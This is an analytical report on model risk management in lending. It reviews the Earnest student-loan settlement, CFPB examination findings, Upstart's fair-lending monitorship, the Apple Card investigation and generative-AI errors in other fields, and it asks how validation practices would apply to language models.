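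Several industry participants in Bank of England discussions said the traditional approach to validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). They objected mainly to its emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Firms that pay for validation have an interest in making it lighter, but this proposal isn't obviously lighter, since it would require more work from the roughly half of surveyed firms that don't report ongoing monitoring.

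American mortgage companies are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 MISMO (2026), the mortgage industry's standards body, released a framework called FRAME that includes a template for an AI policy, an inventory of AI systems and a risk assessment. Rick Hill of the MBA, who contributed to it, said that "organizations cannot manage risk they cannot see". The industry still needs a basic guide to listing its AI systems, so it can't yet answer surveys about them reliably, and some lenders will have undercounted.

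## Documented failures in automated lending

As of early December 2026, a search of lawsuits, regulators' orders, buyback disputes, incident databases and press reports found no documented case in which a generative model miscalculated a borrower's income or wrongly decided a loan application. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because such errors could easily stay hidden. The failures on record involve older statistical models, or generative models doing other kinds of work.

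In Chrisman Commentary's *AI Hallucinations Could Cause Mortgage Lenders Millions in Potential Financial Harm* (2026), a columnist warned about plausible but false output from generative models but had to take examples from outside lending: a newspaper's reading list, a consultant's report and a law firm's court filing.

Lawyers link AI to mortgage disputes. According to Martinez (2026), in *Attorneys*, AI is adding to lenders' legal risks, including the risk of more repurchase requests. These requests could increase because lenders' AI misreads documents or because loan buyers use AI to find ordinary mistakes faster. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, describes borrowers who sue mortgage servicers without a lawyer. Attorneys find invented citations in these suits and blame AI. If they are right, the errors came from generative AI that the borrowers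 used.

### Why errors in loan files may stay hidden

Federal agencies keep most examination findings confidential. The CFPB publishes summaries, but it removes the lenders' names and generally writes "institutions" in the plural even when a finding may concern only one.

Buyback records show the type of error but not which tool made it. Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider* lists top defects by type, such as miscalculated base pay or rental income. If a language model divided two years of overtime pay by 12 months instead of 24, the loan would fall into the same categories as loans with underwriters' manual errors.

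Few of these disputes lead to a public explanation of what went wrong. American Banker's *Lenders are taking more repurchase demands to court* describes Rocket's case against Sharp Loan over loans the brokerage had arranged. Sharp Loan denied the accusations but didn't discuss the loans in detail. A commentator in the article couldn't recall a brokerage taking such a case to trial and noted that "sometimes it's cheaper to settle". The article also cites Freddie Mac's finding that repurchase demands on performing loans were 26% lower at the end of 2025 than earlier in the year. That is mild evidence against a wave of AI errors, but a fall in errors by people could hide a rise in errors by software.

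Many errors would never reach a buyer's reviewers. Suppose 60 of 10,000 files still have the wrong income after an underwriter's check, with 30 overstated and 30 understated. A loan buyer has no reason to complain about the understated incomes. If it buys the 30 loans with overstated incomes and reviews one in 50 of its loans at random, it has a 55% chance of reviewing none of those 30.

The lender's own staff may also miss a model's errors, and errors that nobody notices go unrecorded. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which workers stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

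### Earnest and the student loan scorecard

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell emphasised Earnest's use of AI in her office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). But the model most at issue was a scorecard for refinancing student loans, with variables and weights that people had chosen.

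The details are allegations from the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them and any violation of the law, and it settled without admitting anything, so no court has ruled on them.

Until September 2017, the scorecard included the average default rate of former students of the applicant's school. The toy scorecard can include this variable by adding 0.1 to z for each percentage point of the school's default rate above 5%. With the same pay, debts and payment history, the first mortgage applicant then has a default probability of 6.0% if the school's rate is 5% and 14.7% if it is 15%. The attorney general alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

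Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce its refinancing decisions. A model that copies past decisions can match them perfectly and still be bad at predicting who will repay. Outcomes analysis would reveal this only if Earnest compared the model's scores with actual defaults, not with its underwriters' choices. A lender that fine-tunes a language model on its old approvals and refusals could make the same mistake.

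Until 2018, underwriters could also override the scorecard on both approval and price. Earnest gave them a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance those factors, and it had no practice of recording exceptions. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Ongoing monitoring should catch heavy use of overrides, but Earnest couldn't count them without records.

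The allegations about adverse action notices are the most relevant to language models. Employees who refused an applicant chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu omitted education variables that the models used, so an employee who needed a missing reason picked a different one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without being able to see how the underwriting model had reached its decision.

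Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. An accuracy test would not have flagged this rule, because it worked as intended. Earnest required someone to certify to its compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but according to the attorney general, the officer never received a certificate.

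The settlement requires Earnest to adopt a model risk management policy, test its underwriting models for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update, and keep records of each decision for four years. Earnest must also be able to validate the accuracy of every reason on every notice. These terms are demanding for a nonbank lender, which the federal model risk guidance has never covered.

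The terms of the Earnest settlement would be hard to meet with a commercial language model. The settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated decision-making in underwriting, with no exception for generative models. Earnest must list the data used to train each model and the parameters of each version in use, which the developer of a commercial language model would rarely disclose. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models. The terms don't ban language models from recommending decisions, but in practice they favour scorecards.

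### What federal examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) covers credit card and car lenders that used scoring models, some built with machine learning. Its findings carry more weight than the Earnest allegations because examiners had access to the lenders' models and data, though no court reviewed the findings. None of them concerns a generative model.

At the card lenders, examiners found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. The lenders hadn't searched adequately for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. The examiners did their own search, using free, publicly available software to adjust the models while keeping the same algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well as the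 original.

Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs, many of them unusual in credit scoring. The lenders had no adequate process for checking these inputs for fair lending risks before using them. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. Someone with the authority to question the purpose of each input and remove those that were poorly justified would have provided effective challenge.

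Examiners also found that the car lenders had never validated the method they used to choose the reasons on their refusal notices. Even a lender that had tested its scoring model carefully might not have known whether those reasons were right.

The CFPB didn't name the lenders, so they have not replied publicly. It reported that the card lenders had begun looking for alternative models and that the car lenders had sent updated policies and validation reports, which examiners were still reviewing.

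Since July 2026, the CFPB's rule has been that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims, so its examiners would have little basis for ordering such a search under that law. The finding about refusal notices is unaffected because lenders must still give accurate reasons.

### Upstart and the dispute over a fairer model

Upstart runs a platform that underwrites and prices consumer loans using machine learning and data such as applicants' education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published research concluding that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, test the platform as an independent monitor.

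Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports. The firm found no quantitative evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but cautioned that its method couldn't detect proxies that arise when a machine learning model combines several variables. It also found that Black applicants had lower approval rates, by a margin large enough to warrant a search for alternatives. Such gaps aren't violations by themselves, and Relman Colfax said they are not unusual in credit models.

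Relman Colfax identified an alternative model that would probably have been workable and would have narrowed the gap. But Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, as the firm explains on its website. The firm therefore recommended a method for future updates instead of a specific replacement.

Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose before it stops being a reasonable substitute. Any measure of accuracy is uncertain because it depends on which borrowers are sampled. Suppose Upstart's model scores 80.0, with a likely range of 79.0 to 81.0, and the fairer model scores 79.6, which is within that range.

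- Relman Colfax would ask whether 79.6 falls within the existing model's likely range. It does, so the firm would presume that the alternative serves the business as well.
- Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly. Because both models score the same borrowers, much of the luck of the sample cancels out, and the difference might be 0.4 points, give or take 0.2. The alternative is reliably worse, so Upstart would reject it.

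Upstart's method is better for testing whether the alternative is less accurate. But the existing model was built to maximise accuracy, so a fairer one will often score at least slightly lower, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing".

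Upstart had a business reason for its strict standard, because it depends on outside lenders and investors who care about small differences in accuracy. The evidence on whether this alternative would have hurt them much was mixed. Relman Colfax found the alternative practically indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone, rather than default and early repayment together. The firm also acknowledged that a court might prefer Upstart's standard.

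Lenders can use ordinary model risk practice to settle such disputes in advance. Relman Colfax points out that some lenders tolerate a drop in performance, such as 5%, between a model's development data and later data. A lender that accepts a 5% drop without rebuilding its model would find it hard to justify rejecting a fairer model for performing 1% worse. It should write down its tolerance before it searches for alternatives, since it could otherwise choose a limit that excludes the models it finds.

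Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate falls below 90% of the comparison group's. In the joint announcement from Upstart (2024), Nat Hoopes, its head of government affairs, said Upstart's own measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the recommendations it had declined. Relman Colfax did not verify this claim. Hoopes also said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". That is too strong, because Relman Colfax found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, though none large enough to meet its threshold for further review.

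Earlier, in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models*, Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide challenge and attributed it to decades of racial inequities, including in credit scores. Those inequities may explain much of the gap, but another model might still narrow it with little loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax doubted that many other companies would have shared as much data, so Upstart's problems may be better documented than its competitors' but no worse.

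### Gaps without an established cause

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits within days to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

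For each person who complained to the department, the bank could also identify the factors behind its decision, such as missed payments or existing debt.

The department found no unlawful bias in the underwriting, but it criticised customer service and transparency. Staff couldn't explain credit limits to customers, and Goldman Sachs made new cardholders wait six months to appeal. The department attributed some of this to the rush to launch. The bank dropped the waiting period, and in June 2020 it and Apple introduced a programme to help refused applicants qualify. Testing how staff would handle a surprising limit might have prevented the dispute.

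The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, still lists the allegation as Incident 92 (*Report 1396*). Its entries are useful leads but don't establish what happened.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 618* concerns mortgage approvals at Navy Federal Credit Union, which uses automated underwriting. A CNN investigation in December 2023 found that the credit union was more than twice as likely to deny a Black applicant as a white one. US senators then asked HUD and the CFPB to review the gap, according to an article in the database. Navy Federal replied that CNN's analysis left out credit scores and other factors that lenders need. Approval rates alone cannot show whether the software, the underwriters or differences in applicants' finances produced the gap.

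### The same problems with a language model

The table shows which established practice was most likely to catch each problem and how well that practice would work if a language model had recommended the decisions.

| Problem | Status | Practice most likely to catch it | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest's unrecorded overrides | Alleged, denied | Ongoing monitoring | Works, if staff log every change they make |
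| Earnest's wrong refusal reasons | Alleged, denied | Validation of the notices | Harder, since the model's explanation may be false |
| Card lenders' failure to look for fairer models | Examiners' finding | Outcomes analysis by group, then a search | Lender can try other prompts or vendors, but usually can't retrain the model |
| Car lenders' unreviewed inputs | Examiners' finding | Conceptual soundness | Much harder, since the model takes in whole documents |
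| Upstart's approval gap | Monitor's finding, not a violation | Outcomes analysis by group | Works for approvals, but the model may change first |
| Apple Card's unexplained limits | No unlawful discrimination found | Documentation of each decision | Records the answer, but not reliably the reason |

Outcomes analysis by group carries over best because it needs only the decisions and an estimate of each applicant's group.

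### Generative failures in other work

Three cases from other fields have a known cause because someone responsible admitted using AI. Chrisman Commentary describes all three.

Deloitte wrote an A$440,000 report for the Australian government on a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report contained several errors, and Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but maintained that the corrections didn't affect the report's findings.

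In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, whose comparison of the 2011 and 2026 guidance is cited above, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in Manhattan for a filing in which AI had introduced invented cases and misquotations. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only 5 of which existed. The outside publisher that supplied the list acknowledged using AI.

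A credit memo could fail in the same way, by citing a contract or a sales figure that doesn't exist, and page references help catch the error only if a reviewer checks the cited pages.

The columnist also repeats estimates that such errors cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024, or more than $100 billion worldwide, but gives no method for either figure, so they are a poor basis for estimating what a lender might lose.

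Outsiders caught two of these errors. Opposing counsel found the false citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing, and readers noticed the invented books. Opposing counsel had the document, knew enough to check it and had a strong reason to object, which is close to what regulators mean by effective challenge. A borrower who is refused a loan also knows enough to check the lender's income calculation and has a strong reason to object, but usually doesn't see it.
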